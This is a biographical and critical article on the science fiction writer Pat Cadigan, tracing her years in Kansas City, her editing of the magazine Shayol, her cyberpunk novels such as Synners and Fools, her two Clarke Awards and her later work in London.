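# Pat Cadigan: the career of a cyberpunk writer

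## How did Pat Cadigan become a writer in Kansas City?

Pat Cadigan (born 10 September 1953 in Schenectady, New York) is a British science fiction writer best known for *Synners* (1991) and *Fools* (1992). Both novels won the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British jury prize for the best science fiction novel first published in the United Kingdom in the previous year. Critics usually class both as cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction that emerged in the 1980s and is set in near futures of advanced computing, crime, poverty and corporate power. Cadigan has lived in London since 1996, but she learned to write fiction around Kansas City, mostly at night, while working full-time at a greeting-card company.

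### Fitchburg, Amherst and Lawrence

Pat Cadigan, then named Patricia Oren Kearney, grew up below the poverty line in Fitchburg, Massachusetts. Decades later, she told Kerry Ryan in an interview that people expected a girl from her neighbourhood to be pregnant at fifteen. Her mother, who had left her father, warned her that a woman who wanted to write would have to be ten times better just to compete with barely competent men.

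In *Pat Cadigan*, a 1998 conversation with Hans Persson, Cadigan said she thought her storytelling habit probably came from her mother, who told her ingenious stories. Teachers had urged her mother to become a journalist during the Depression, but her mother felt unable to accept her own brother's offer to pay for college. Cadigan wanted to be a writer early on, from about the moment she found out that people wrote books and that books "didn't just sort of magically congeal on the bookshelves".

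As a child, Cadigan learned science from Isaac Asimov's popular science books. In Eby's interview *The Queen of Cyberpunk*, she named Cordwainer Smith and Philip K. Dick as her biggest influences, along with the experimental New Wave science fiction of the 1960s and anyone who appeared in Judith Merril's annual anthologies.

She went to the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1970 to study theatre and met her first husband, Rufus Cadigan, there. According to *Pat Cadigan* (2016), a profile in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, they transferred to the University of Kansas in Lawrence so that he could do a doctorate and she could finish her first degree. She graduated in 1975, then took a couple of semesters of graduate English, which persuaded her that she was not an academic.

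At the University of Kansas, Cadigan studied writing under James Gunn, a science fiction writer on the faculty. He had taught one of the first university courses in science fiction in 1969, as Christopher McKitterick's *James Gunn bio* relates. Gunn would criticise her stories in detail and show her how bad they were, she told Ryan, and yet "I never felt crushed or defeated", because he treated the effort and the ideas behind them as serious. He was quiet about it, and she listened. She kept his manner in mind when she taught in the 1990s at Clarion West, a workshop for new writers.

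### The 1976 Worldcon and Tom Reamy's studio

Cadigan entered the social world of science fiction through Worldcon, the World Science Fiction Convention, which meets in a different city each year. In 1976 it came to Kansas City as MidAmeriCon. She joined the organising committee and became its liaison to the guest of honour, the novelist Robert A. Heinlein.

Heinlein was a demanding guest to look after. He was guest of honour for the third time, and he would sign books only for people who could show that they had given blood or that a doctor had turned them down as donors, as Steven H Silver recounts in Uncanny Magazine's *A Brief History of MidAmeriCon*. The convention also gave the Hugo Awards, the science fiction prizes that Worldcon's members vote on, their own ceremony instead of presenting them at the traditional banquet. Cadigan appeared on stage at the ceremony, days before her twenty-third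 birthday, in a comic routine with the toastmaster, Bob Tucker. Heinlein was very late, and Tucker stalled by finding excuses to kiss her, according to SciFi4Me's *Worldcon 74*, a report of a panel at which Cadigan reminisced forty years later. Heinlein dedicated his novel *Friday* (1982) in part to Cadigan, who had been his liaison at the convention.

She was also working for Tom Reamy, a fantasy writer from Texas who ran a graphics studio in Kansas City. She set type there every day and prepared the galleys for the convention's publications, including the first hardcover souvenir book issued by any Worldcon. So before she sold any fiction, she knew how pages were put together and knew many of the people whose work filled them. The job ended when Reamy died on 4 November 1977, at forty-two by the dates in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Reamy, Tom*, and Cadigan looked for other work.

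### Ten years of greeting cards

Cadigan worked for about ten years as a writer and editor at Hallmark Cards, the greeting-card company based in Kansas City. *Pat Cadigan* in Fancyclopedia, an encyclopedia compiled by science fiction fans, describes the cards as humorous. Cadigan told Persson that she wrote some in rhyme, in twelve lines of iambic pentameter, the ten-syllable line of Shakespeare's plays.

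Cadigan's accounts of what the job taught her all date from long afterwards, but they agree with one another. When Alexander Páez interviewed her in Copenhagen in 2015, he passed on a question from the novelist Lisa Tuttle about whether writing cards had helped her fiction. Cadigan answered that she had learned to write to order, very specifically and in a limited time, and that a writer who approaches a subject from different angles can write anything. She said she had also learned a good deal about business and the corporate world, which she used indirectly. Corporations that buy and sell talent appear throughout her cyberpunk, and she invented them while working for a company that paid people to express feelings in greeting cards.

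The subject came up again three years later, when an interviewer remarked on how many tie-ins (books commissioned to accompany a film, series or comic) she had been writing. "I'm an old assignment writer," she said in Thornton's *Interview with Pat Cadigan* (2018), adding that she could have written them in iambic pentameter too. That background helps explain the rest of her career, since an assignment writer works to a length, subject and deadline set by someone else and finds interest in what can be done within them.

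In the early years, Cadigan wrote fiction around her day job. She came home, took a break, wrote until nearly morning, slept for two hours and went back to work. She also wrote through the weekend.

### *Chacal* and *Shayol*

Cadigan spent some of those spare hours on other people's writing. Arnie Fenner, an artist and designer whom she married in 1978, had started *Chacal*, a magazine devoted mostly to sword and sorcery, the branch of fantasy about warriors and magic. It lasted two issues, which Fancyclopedia's *Arnie Fenner* dates to 1976 and 1977. Author Wars' *Chacal #2, Spring 1977* lists the second issue at 76 pages and $3.50, with Fenner as publisher and editor and Cadigan as associate editor.

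They then replaced *Chacal* with a new magazine (Miller and Contento, 2002, in *Chacal*), which they named *Shayol* after a planet in a story by Cordwainer Smith. It was a semiprozine, a magazine between amateur and professional, usually produced by a few people in their spare time. Miller and Contento (2002), in *Shayol*, list seven issues, with one a year from 1977 to 1980, two in 1982, and the last in 1985. During that time, the publisher's address moved from Kansas City to Overland Park, a suburb on the Kansas side.

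Sources disagree about who edited *Shayol*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Cadigan, Pat* names Cadigan as editor for the whole run. But according to Author Wars' *Shayol, #1 November 1977*, the first issue's colophon, which lists the staff, names Fenner as both publisher and editor. (The colophon may not be fully reliable, since it dates the issue August 1977 while the contents page gives November.) By the second issue, Cadigan was executive editor and Fenner only publisher, as Author Wars' *Shayol, #2 February 1978* shows. Author Wars' *Shayol, #7 Fall/Winter 1985* lists her under the same title and him as publisher and designer. Most likely, Fenner carried his double role over from *Chacal* for one issue, after which they divided the work by trade, with Cadigan handling the text and Fenner the design.

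People noticed *Shayol* mainly for its look, with its slick paper, large format, full-page art and careful design. In the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Shayol*, the critic Peter Nicholls wrote that it "seemed almost created to prove a point about magazines not having to look tacky". He thought it the most spectacular science fiction and fantasy magazine of its time, though far from the most regular. But according to Rich Horton's *Review of Shayol #2, February 1978* (2019), Fenner used much of his share of the second issue's editorial to complain about how badly the first had been printed.

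Horton's review also describes what readers got for three dollars. The second issue had a long interview with the illustrator Tim Kirk and a story by Harlan Ellison. It also printed Ellison's open letter about that year's Worldcon in Arizona, where he planned to spend no money because the state had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. An obituary of Reamy appeared next to his short story about a woman who waits at a truck stop for a rodeo cowboy. Contributors over the magazine's run included Michael Bishop, C. J. Cherryh, Tanith Lee, Lisa Tuttle and Howard Waldrop, all professionals who could have sold their work elsewhere.

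*Shayol* won the Balrog Award, a fantasy prize of the period, for best amateur publication in 1979 and 1983, and the World Fantasy Award in the non-professional category in 1981, according to Fancyclopedia's *Shayol* entry. Cadigan and Fenner stopped after the seventh issue, which is marked "Final issue" in its colophon. Nicholls explains that they had proved they could do it. They also had a son, born in July 1985, a few months before that issue appeared.

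### Two dates for one debut

Reference works give different dates for the start of Cadigan's career as a writer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and Locus date it to February 1978, when her story "Death from Exposure" appeared in the second issue of *Shayol*. Others date it to 1980. They differ on whether to count that story, since Cadigan was the magazine's executive editor at the time and the story had no outside buyer.

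It is a novella of about 20,000 words. Two policewomen who are given trivial jobs, such as arresting flashers, find a woman who has turned to stone. They think it's a prank until more statues appear, and the flashers turn out to be connected. Horton, one of the few critics to have revisited the story, found the final revelation about the two partners believable and affecting, but thought the novella should have been about half as long. Cadigan was also the editor who published it, so she may have had nobody to tell her it was too long. It still won the 1979 Balrog Award for short fiction.

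Cadigan dates her career from the first time a stranger paid her for a story. She told Persson that she had sent a story to a professional magazine as early as 1973 and submitted regularly from 1975. In 1975 or 1976 she nearly sold a story to a magazine called *Vortex*, but it went out of business first. She was later glad that her career had not begun with that story. She made her first professional sale, "Criers and Killers", in 1979, and it was published in 1980. According to Author Wars' *Criers and Killers*, it appeared in *New Dimensions 11*, a paperback anthology from Pocket Books. Cadigan thinks her work from those years showed little potential, and she estimates that she had published perhaps half a dozen stories before her ability improved sharply.

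### Building a name in the magazines

Short fiction suited Cadigan because she had a full-time job. She explained in Cyberpunks' *An Interview With Cyberpunk Legend Pat Cadigan* that she could finish a story while working, but could not keep up the momentum a novel needed. Short fiction was also the normal route for new writers at the time. They sold stories to magazines, and readers, then book editors, came to recognise their names.

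In 1981 Cadigan had two stories in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* and one in a Berkley anthology. *Asimov's Science Fiction* took a story in 1982. *Omni*, a glossy science magazine that ran fiction, printed "Vengeance Is Yours" in May 1983 and went on to publish her regularly. In "Pretty Boy Crossover" (*Asimov's*, January 1986), a young man at a nightclub has the chance to give up his body and live on as data. The story was a finalist for the Nebula Award, which professional science fiction writers vote on. "Angel" (*Asimov's*, May 1987) was nominated for the Nebula, the Hugo and the World Fantasy Award.

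Ellen Datlow, who bought fiction for *Omni*, and Gardner Dozois, who took over *Asimov's* in the middle of the decade, both helped Cadigan improve a great deal. "I am who I am because I wrote short fiction for Ellen Datlow," she told Locus. Datlow taught her to cut ruthlessly and to serve only the story. Before that she had indulged herself, which is more or less Horton's complaint about "Death from Exposure". Dozois taught her how to arrange sentences and make words more powerful. From these lessons she developed a routine of writing all the words, leaving them alone for a time, then coming back to cut the needless ones.

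Many of the resulting stories are in the first person, and a Strange Horizons essay on the collection *Patterns* (1989) highlights their attention to voice and to how a character perceives things. John Clute observes in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction that the settings are usually urban and usually Californian, yet often carry "a sense of windswept, prairie desolation". This apparently reflects Kansas, where Cadigan was writing.

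### "Rock On" and *Mirrorshades*

Cadigan had never had allergies before she moved to the Midwest, where she developed hay fever. Every August and September she had to take antihistamines, which made her "high as a kite", as she told Thornton. She wrote most of "Rock On", the story that linked her name to cyberpunk, under their influence.

Its narrator, Gina, is a "sinner", a pun on synthesiser. Bands plug into her through sockets in her skull, and her brain turns their music into the pictures and sensations that the audience buys. Rock and roll is nearly extinct, and few people still remember it well enough to do this, so Gina is valuable and also a kind of property. She has run away from the star who depends on her. A minor band picks her up and uses her, and then the star comes and gets her back. Tanya Brown, in the magazine Strange Horizons, reads the story as being about exploitation,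 burnout and the subversion of the self. The technology matters chiefly as a way for some people to use others up. Cadigan later returned to Gina and her world in *Synners*.

Michael Bishop, who had written for *Shayol*, published the story in his 1984 anthology *Light Years and Dark*, where Bruce Sterling read it. Sterling was a Texan novelist who also put out *Cheap Truth*, a polemical newsletter for the writers who were about to become known as cyberpunks, under the pseudonym Vincent Omniaveritas. Under that name, he mailed Cadigan a dozen or so issues. She was pleased and surprised to find her name in them alongside those of writers she admired. She also worked out who had sent them, because Lewis Shiner, another of the group, whom she and Fenner had published in *Shayol*, had once mailed her a key to everyone's pseudonyms. She didn't tell Sterling she knew until he admitted it.

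Sterling reprinted "Rock On" in *Mirrorshades* (1986), the anthology that presented cyberpunk to the public as a movement. Cadigan was the anthology's only female contributor. She has never claimed to have been at the centre of the movement. Sterling and Shiner were in Texas, John Shirley in California and William Gibson in Vancouver, while she was in the Kansas City suburbs without a computer. She told Páez that some people thought she did not belong among the cyberpunks because she was "a girl". By the time she heard that she was a cyberpunk, she had a baby and a full-time job. She signed the contract for "Pretty Boy Crossover" the day after her son was born, and in her author's note for *Asimov's* she called herself the first "cybermom".

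She went to a large convention in Texas that summer for a cyberpunk panel, which went badly. A stranger who knew nothing about the subject had taken over as moderator, and the novelist Orson Scott Card complained from the audience that the panellists were only telling everyone how great they were. Cadigan answered that she had not yet had a chance to talk about how great she was. Sterling, Shiner and Shirley left. She stayed with Rudy Rucker and Greg Bear because she felt she had come too far to walk out.

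### Leaving the day job

The book editors did notice her, as the system was meant to ensure. Bantam published *Mindplayers*, a fix-up (a novel made from earlier short stories joined by new material), in August 1987. Cadigan had written it from ten or eleven at night until two in the morning, after caring for her son all evening.

She left Hallmark that year, after the book came out. From what she told Persson, her son was about two years and two months old, which puts the date in September. She had always wanted to write full time, and she felt she was missing too much of his childhood while she was at the office. Fenner kept his job at Hallmark. Her son soon had no memory of her going out to work and was firmly against the idea, so when he interrupted her writing, she would warn him that she would have to get a job if he didn't let her write.

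## What do the novels do, and why did two of them win the Clarke Award?

Apart from tie-ins, Cadigan has published five novels. *Mindplayers* came out in 1987, *Synners* in 1991 and *Fools* a year later. Two detective novels followed, *Tea from an Empty Cup* in 1998 and *Dervish Is Digital* in 2000. In all five, people use a machine to get into someone else's mind or out of their own life, and then have trouble knowing who they are. When Jennifer Powell interviewed her in 2001 on The WELL, an early online community, Cadigan called identity "My Personal Question" and said that if she had ever settled it in therapy, she probably wouldn't have anything to write about.

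### *Mindplayers*

*Mindplayers* grew out of a series of stories Cadigan had been writing about a character called Deadpan Allie. She had been trying to sell a different novel to Shawna McCarthy, an editor at Bantam's science fiction line, Spectra. McCarthy didn't like that novel, but she liked the Allie stories and proposed combining them into a fix-up. Cadigan told Cyberpunks that she went to New York, where they looked at the stories together and drew up a loose outline. McCarthy thought the finished draft lacked something, so Cadigan added material until both were happy. Brown, in Strange Horizons, traces the book to "The Pathosfinder" (1981) and "Nearly Departed" (1983), among other stories.

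Allie Haas lives in a near future where people take on short spells of mental illness for fun. She tries a "madcap", a device meant to make her briefly paranoid, but the paranoia doesn't wear off. A mindplayer, a kind of therapist who enters patients' minds, has to cure her. The Brain Police then let her choose between prison and training as a mindplayer. She has to learn her way around her own mind as well as her patients', and finds that her identity is less secure than she thought.

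The novel was a finalist for the Philip K. Dick Award, an American prize for science fiction first published in paperback. Clute is much harsher in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. He thinks the book loses the intensity of Cadigan's short fiction and treats its subject "in simplistic fashion", as if a mind were a series of inner dramas that a healer with the right tools could enter. He adds that Roger Zelazny had examined the same idea far more painfully in *The Dream Master* (1966). These judgements don't really conflict, because Clute was comparing the novel with Cadigan's own best stories and with Zelazny, while the award's judges only had to compare it with the year's other paperbacks. The book's structure may also be partly to blame, since following a therapist from case to case gives a novel plenty of episodes but not much tension.

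### Four years of reading and typing

*Synners* takes Gina and the sockets from "Rock On", but Cadigan did not make the novel from existing stories. She told Thornton that it isn't a true sequel, because what happens to Gina in the novel needn't follow from what happens in the story.

*Synners* needed a great deal of research. Cadigan had no scientific background, and once she was well into the book she realized she would have to teach herself neuroscience and technology that was then very new, such as nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices. She searched bookshops and libraries for books on brain function, took notes by hand and then organized them, sometimes with a teething baby on her lap. Some days she carried her son in a sling on her chest and reached around him to type. He knew the book as the reason his mother couldn't always play with him. Judging by his age, she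 must have begun it by about 1986, before *Mindplayers* was published and while she still had her day job. She finished in 1990.

### What the sockets do

The novel is set in Los Angeles some time after a big earthquake. Hackers and outcasts live among the wrecked piers of the Manhattan and Hermosa beachfront, now known as the Mimosa. The corporate side of town belongs to companies such as Diversifications, Inc., which sells entertainment and has just bought the rights to a medical invention called sockets.

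Brain implants are already ordinary in this future. They are meant for therapy, but clinics known as "feel-good mills" will fit them in anyone who wants the pleasure. According to Imaginary Instruments, a website about fictional musical instruments, sockets differ from these implants because they are organic rather than synthetic and carry signals out of the brain as well as into it. In one scene, a young hacker named Sam studies the plans, which show sockets going into eight places on the cortex. Each socket spreads a web of fine filaments from its entry point, and a pronged plug fits into the channel in the middle.

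Diversifications wants the sockets for rock videos. Gina and her sometime lover Visual Mark are "synners", the novel's spelling of the job Gina had in "Rock On", and both are middle-aged veterans of the trade. With sockets, Gina no longer has to build an image. She hears the music, a picture forms in her mind, and it changes when she thinks of changing it. The machine takes the picture straight from her head, and customers with sockets can receive it as though it were happening to them. Because customers need brain surgery to get sockets, the company has to sell them the surgery before it can sell them videos. According to Meyers (2019), in *Synners by Pat Cadigan*, it operates on Mark and Gina first so that videos will be ready when the first customers wake from surgery.

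Some users become too attached to the invention. Gina develops something like a craving. When two musicians play her a song while she is unplugged, images build up in her mind with no outlet until she thinks her head will explode, and she drives off to find her machine. Mark has waited all his life for this and soon hardly bothers with his body, which he calls "meat-jail". Gabe Ludovic, Sam's father, is an unhappy employee who escapes his job and failing marriage through simulated adventures with two imaginary companions, Marly and Caritha, whom he sometimes hears when he isn't connected. He never asked for sockets, but his boss catches him and makes the operation a condition of keeping his job.

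The boss had help from Keely, a hacker friend of Sam's. Keely had come across Mark's brain scan and the plans for the sockets, and sent them to Sam in code before he was caught. To stay out of prison, he now works for the company, which controls him with drugs and uses him to spy on Gabe. *Resilient Cyborgs*, an academic study of trauma in the novel, treats Keely and Gabe as the clearest cases of the corporation's power over people. It also notes that sixty per cent of new programming in the novel's world is some kind of porn, a word that now covers food, poverty, war and disasters.

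### A stroke on the network

The disaster happens because sockets work in both directions. They can also cause strokes, and Mark has a massive one while he is connected. It kills his body, but his consciousness has already moved into the network and survives. The stroke enters the network too, where it behaves like a computer virus, copying itself, growing stronger and bringing down communications around the world. It also travels back through the sockets into everyone who is connected, and they either die of it or kill themselves. Gina and Gabe live because they happen to be offline. Despite her reading in neuroscience, Cadigan is vague about how a failure of the blood supply could turn into a program, but the consequences are clear enough once the reader accepts that it could.

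An artificial intelligence called Art Fish, or Dr. Fish, also inhabits the network. It has spread so widely that it warns customers at a drive-through about caffeine. Critics disagree about its origin. *Resilient Cyborgs* describes it as a virus that became self-aware after the hackers fed information into the net, while Meyers describes it as the accidental product of an artificial intelligence meeting a virus vaccine. In both accounts, no company or laboratory set out to build it.

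Art survives the stroke by staying quiet to avoid attracting it. Sam hacks into the dead system and wakes him, and they discover that Mark is still in there too. The hackers reason that if a brain can fall ill online, it should be treatable online too. For protection, Art and Mark withdraw into a modified handheld computer powered by Sam's body. In that cramped space they merge into a single being, Markt, which guides Gina and Gabe as they connect and confront the stroke. The fight centers on Gina's love for Mark, which he never properly returned, and on Gabe's lack of confidence. Gina and Gabe win and end up together. Mark gets his wish to be rid of his body, but he no longer exists as a separate person.

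*Resilient Cyborgs* reads this as an argument that leaving the body behind doesn't free anyone and that giving up the technology isn't possible. That reading fits Gina and Gabe, who have to use their sockets to stop what sockets have caused. It fits Mark less well, because he does escape, though his escape harms a great many other people. Thornton suggested to Cadigan that the women in the book are less willing than the men to give up their bodies. Cadigan said she had never looked at it that way, and had mainly wanted to fill the book's world with more women than readers normally saw and to make it less white.

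### How readers took *Synners*

Clute, who was cool about *Mindplayers*, calls *Synners* "racingly told, linguistically acute" and says it makes full use of its considerable length. He credits it as an early treatment of a disease that passes between people and computers. He also notes that its inventions seem unlikely to change the city around them much, so the future it shows "offers little release". Glenn (2019), in *Diamond Age 75 (26)*, put *Synners* among the 75 best science fiction novels of 1984 to 2003.

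Not everybody enjoyed the length. *Synners, by Pat Cadigan*, on the blog From the Heart of Europe, is positive about Cadigan's recent short fiction but criticises the novel for badly dated technology, too many characters and settings, and a plot that doesn't really start until halfway through. That is a fair warning. The three storylines, about the hackers, the video-makers and Gabe, take a long time to meet, and the stroke that joins them comes late. Cadigan makes readers wait on purpose, or at least refuses to help them along. She told Thornton that she likes books in which she is "in over my head right away" and has to work things out as she reads.

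### *Fools*

*Fools* returns to the future setting of *Mindplayers*, at a stage when people can buy and sell memories and put them into almost anyone. The main character is, or believes she is, a Method actress. Method actors try to feel what their characters feel, and in this world they can have a complete second personality for a part. She comes to in an expensive nightclub with a memory of a murder and no idea how she got there. She doesn't know who died, whether the memory is hers, or which of the increasingly independent people in her head might have committed the murder.

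Brown describes an economy around this technology, with memory addicts, "famine fanciers" and new ways to steal. Cadigan says little about the equipment. The reader experiences its effects directly, because the selves take turns narrating and each has only part of the story.

That made the book hard to follow even in manuscript. The middle section began as a self-contained novella, and Cadigan later wrote a section on either side of it to make what she calls a "Fools sandwich". To keep track of who was talking, she put a different symbol at the start of each passage. When she sent it to *Asimov's*, Sheila Williams, an editor there, told her that it was still too confusing and suggested a different typeface for each voice. A typeface identifies the speaker on every line, whereas a reader who misses a symbol, or forgets which self it stands for, is lost until the next one. Cadigan says the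 idea kept the book from being a mish-mash, though she allows that some people may disagree.

Cadigan expected readers of *Fools* to think she had lost her mind, but Clute admired its "virtuoso concision" and Brown its range of voices. The novel does inside one person's head much of what *Synners* needed a city and a large cast to do.

### Detective Konstantin on the meter

Six years passed before the next novel. Salon's 1998 profile *The return of the queen of cyberpunk* attributes the gap to personal problems and illness.

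*Tea from an Empty Cup* is a fix-up, a novel Cadigan made by joining two novellas commissioned by Keith Ferrell, the editor-in-chief of *Omni*. The first was for an anthology of science fiction about Japan, but the anthology ran late and Ferrell needed the story for the magazine, so he asked her for another to replace it. Her original title for the novel was *Bunraku*, after the Japanese puppet theatre, which suits a story about people controlling bodies that aren't theirs.

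Doré Konstantin, a homicide detective, is investigating the death of a young man named Tom Iguchi. Her investigation leads her into artificial reality, a shared computer-generated world that users pay for by time. She is a beginner there, so she has to learn how to move around, what counts as good manners and what things cost while she looks for a suspect in a ruined version of New York called "post-Apocalyptic Noo Yawk Sitty". Users can change their faces and sexes at will, and what they see depends on their level of access and connection speed. A witness's appearance therefore proves nothing, and two witnesses may not have seen the same place. Reminders of the bill keep interrupting her, an idea Cadigan got when her calling card ran out of credit during a long-distance call to her former husband.

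Salon's profile described the novel as tightly plotted and its world as very close to the text-based online games of the time, with their disguises, prized virtual objects and addicts. Cadigan had spent hardly any time in such games, apart from a short guided tour of one at MIT.

Cadigan wrote *Dervish Is Digital* because she liked Konstantin and wanted more of her. It is the other novel that she did not build from shorter pieces. Konstantin now runs the artificial reality division of Technocrime, where she deals with virtual stalking, copyright violation and people who find ways to freeze billable time. Her former partner is claustrophobic and won't go in at all, and the long sessions begin to wear her down physically. Unlike an ordinary detective, she works in a place where, as Brown observes, everything is a lie of some kind, but the law still requires a real crime and a real culprit.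 Cadigan told Powell that she thought all the great stories were mystery stories first.

Clute found both books fast and often witty, but he felt that Cadigan had used up, at least for the time being, what she could do with the 1980s mixture of cyberspace and virtual reality. He has a point, since the shifting identities and the traffic in experience were already in *Fools*, where they were stranger because the reader had no detective to follow. But the meter does add something, because it makes the price of being in another world part of every scene. Neither book reached the Clarke shortlist, and Cadigan has not published a novel of her own since.

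### The Clarke Awards of 1992 and 1995

The first award surprised Cadigan, who learned that *Synners* was a finalist only when a friend wrote to her. Her mother had brought her up to be a good loser, and she had never minded losing a prize, but she badly wanted this one. She read the competition, and Stephen Baxter's *Raft* convinced her that Baxter would win. When *Fools* was a finalist three years later, she was again sure that someone else would win. Clute rang her in Kansas to say that she had won, and she told him that it wasn't funny and asked who had really won. A few minutes later Paul McAuley, another finalist, rang to congratulate her.

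The Arthur C. Clarke Award's own list of winners and shortlists gives the field for both years:

| Year of award | Winner | Other finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | *Synners* | Stephen Baxter, *Raft*; Gwyneth Jones, *White Queen*; Paul J. McAuley, *Eternal Light*; Richard Paul Russo, *Subterranean Gallery*; Dan Simmons, *The Hyperion Cantos* |
| 1995 | *Fools* | John Barnes, *Mother of Storms*; Gwyneth Jones, *North Wind*; Paul J. McAuley, *Pasquale's Angel*; James Morrow, *Towing Jehovah*; Kristine Kathryn Rusch, *Alien Influences* |

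McAuley and Jones lost to Cadigan both times she won the Clarke Award. Both later won it, McAuley in 1996 and Jones in 2002. In 2003 Jones included *Synners* in a Guardian list of the ten best science fiction books by women.

*Fools*, which Bantam published in 1992, could win in 1995 because the prize goes by first publication in the United Kingdom. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Arthur C. Clarke Award 1995* (2012) dates the ceremony to 20 April 1995, in London, and gives 1994 as the year of eligibility. Brown dates the British edition to 1995, which would have been too late. The delay may have helped, because British publication a year earlier would have put *Fools* up against Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* and Jeff Noon's *Vurt*, the 1994 winner.

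The same rule affected *Synners*. It lost the Nebula to Michael Swanwick's *Stations of the Tide* and came only ninth among science fiction novels in *Locus* magazine's readers' poll, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1992*. None of the eight novels ahead of it was on the 1992 Clarke shortlist. Swanwick's novel reached the shortlist a year later and lost to Marge Piercy's *He, She and It*. The British judges therefore chose Cadigan from a different set of books, rather than preferring her to the American favourites.

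The award's list gives no reasons for the judges' decisions, but the way they work probably favoured her. As the chair of the judges explained to Five Books, a handful of judges read the submissions, settle on a shortlist and then argue about it. Voters in a poll choose from the books they happen to have read and liked. A novel that begins in the middle of things and makes sense only after a hundred pages, or on a second reading, has a better chance with readers who are obliged to finish it. Cadigan drew a similar lesson from her second win: "You can do crazy innovative work and still get noticed."

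One enthusiastic member can also sway a small jury, which is why Cadigan makes a point of saying that nobody who judged *Fools* had judged *Synners*. She told Thornton that she won the second award "fair and square". The claim about the jurors rests on her word, though the 1995 panel is on record: David Barrett (chair), Chris Amies, John Gribbin, David Langford, Maggie McDonald, Mark Plummer and David Seed. If she is right, a single loyal supporter on the jury can't explain both prizes.

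Nobody else won the award twice until 2005, when China Miéville, who had won in 2001 for *Perdido Street Station*, won again for *Iron Council*. Geoff Ryman, who had first won in 1990, won his second in 2006, and Miéville won a third time in 2010.

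## What has Cadigan done since moving to London?

Cadigan moved to London with her young son in August 1996. She had hoped to emigrate since at least the spring of 1995, when Chris Fowler, the Londoner who became her third husband, was staying with her in Kansas. She became a British citizen in late 2014.

In London she finished the two novels about the detective Konstantin. Since then she has mostly written short stories and tie-ins.

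### On the set of *Lost in Space*

When *Tea from an Empty Cup* came out in 1998, *Synners* was out of print. "Don't get me started," Cadigan told Salon, which suggested that good sales of the new book might persuade a publisher to reissue the old ones. She preferred to talk about a day she had just spent at Industrial Light and Magic, George Lucas's special effects company, interviewing people for a book about the making of *The Mummy*. It was her second making-of book, after one on the film *Lost in Space*.

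The work suited her. On the set of *Lost in Space* she watched Gary Oldman play a scene with no other actors, responding only to cues from a computer, and learned that the word for this was "syn-thespian". She was delighted that it was so close to her own "synners". At Industrial Light and Magic she saw someone blend an actor's performance with computer-generated images so easily that it would have been science fiction when she was writing *Synners*. She said *The Mummy* wasn't a cyberpunk film but was made in a cyberpunk way, which she liked even better.

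In 1999 Cadigan published two books written for hire. *Promised Land* was a *Lost in Space* novel, and *Avatar* was a short book for The Web, a series for young readers in which established science fiction authors shared a setting.

Cadigan may also have been working on a third Konstantin novel. The Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona's profile of her credits her with six novels, the latest being *Reality Used to be a Friend of Mine*, a police procedural set in artificial reality. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction does not list this book, and Brown, writing in 2011, still called *Dervish Is Digital* her most recent novel. Probably Cadigan or a publisher announced the book and it never appeared.

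### Evenings on Oxford Street

For five years Cadigan hosted a monthly evening of science fiction readings and discussion at the Borders bookshop on Oxford Street, as Brown records in Strange Horizons. She also organised panels and readings at the Science Museum as part of the annual Clarke Award ceremony. These events must have kept British readers aware of her when they could not easily buy her novels.

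By then she was writing fewer long works because she was caring for her mother, who had minded Cadigan's son in Kansas while Cadigan wrote and had later moved to London. Cadigan looked after her for more than ten years, with Fowler's help, and took on stories because she could finish them between her mother's phone calls. She told Cyberpunks that she could write only short fiction for the first dozen years of the century. That is true of her own work, but she also published four tie-in books in 2004 and 2005. The plot of a tie-in is worked out in advance, which may be why she could write one when she couldn't manage a novel of her own.

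Cadigan's stories from these years include "Tales from the Big Dark", a series set on a space station that shelters people abducted by aliens. Its main character, Hannah, is a human who gets on uneasily with both the aliens and the other humans. By 2011, NewCon Press, a small British publisher, had included three of the stories in its anthologies.

That year Cadigan announced on her blog that Gollancz, a British science fiction publisher, would bring all her work back into print. Gollancz was setting up SF Gateway, a scheme to reissue thousands of out-of-print titles as ebooks. *Synners* would join its SF Masterworks series of classics, and the collections *Patterns* and *Dirty Work* would become ebooks. *Mindplayers*, *Fools* and *Tea from an Empty Cup* would share one volume, which came out in 2013.

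### Going out for sushi

Cadigan's best-known work since the move is "The Girl-Thing Who Went Out for Sushi," a novelette (longer than a short story but shorter than a novella). Jonathan Strahan commissioned it for his anthology *Edge of Infinity* (2012). He wanted stories set in the future of our solar system, without faster-than-light travel.

She explained to Thornton how she got from there to an octopus. People who live away from Earth have to do something about gravity. They could remake a planet to resemble Earth, but that is enormously expensive. They could live in habitats that spin to imitate gravity, but she reasoned that a blackout would cut off the gravity as well as the lights. It would be cheaper to adapt people to weightlessness, and she thought the octopus had a suitable body because it floats more or less weightlessly in water. Octopuses also live under great pressure, so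 she supposed they could stand acceleration.

The blackout is the weak step in her reasoning, since a habitat spinning freely in a vacuum would keep spinning without power. But her argument about cost doesn't depend on it. She used the idea to create a society in which some people have chosen nonhuman bodies.

A reader's blog post by sawyl (2013), *The Girl-Thing Who Stepped Out for Sushi*, describes a story set in orbit around Jupiter a few hundred years from now. People who have changed their bodies to suit space call themselves sushi and ordinary humans two-steppers. The narrator, Arkae, is an "octo". Fry, a two-stepper known on Earth for her brains and as a beauty queen, breaks her leg in an accident and decides to "go out for sushi", or have her own body changed. People on Earth raise legal and social objections.

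Halfway through writing the story, Cadigan realised it was a parable about trans people. She had been drawing on what her friend Roz Kaveney, a writer and critic, had told her about transitioning, including how to deal with friends, family and the law. This seems to be why so many of Fry's troubles come from other people's claims on her old body. Having an octo narrate also helps, because Arkae sees the new body as normal and thinks the objections need explaining. Cadigan showed the finished story to some of her trans friends, who loved it. She couldn't think of a title, so she put a makeshift one on the manuscript and hoped Strahan would improve on it, but he told her she already had the title.

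The story won the 2013 Hugo Award for best novelette, according to The Hugo Awards' *2013 Hugo Awards* (2013). It also won the Seiun, the Japanese equivalent of the Hugo. It won a Locus Award too, her third after "Angel" and *Patterns*, according to Worlds Without End's *The Girl-Thing Who Went Out For Sushi*. Her previous Hugo nomination had come twenty years earlier, and most people, including her friends, thought she had won one long before. She has said she had been a full-time writer for 33 years by then, but that count includes her last seven years at Hallmark.

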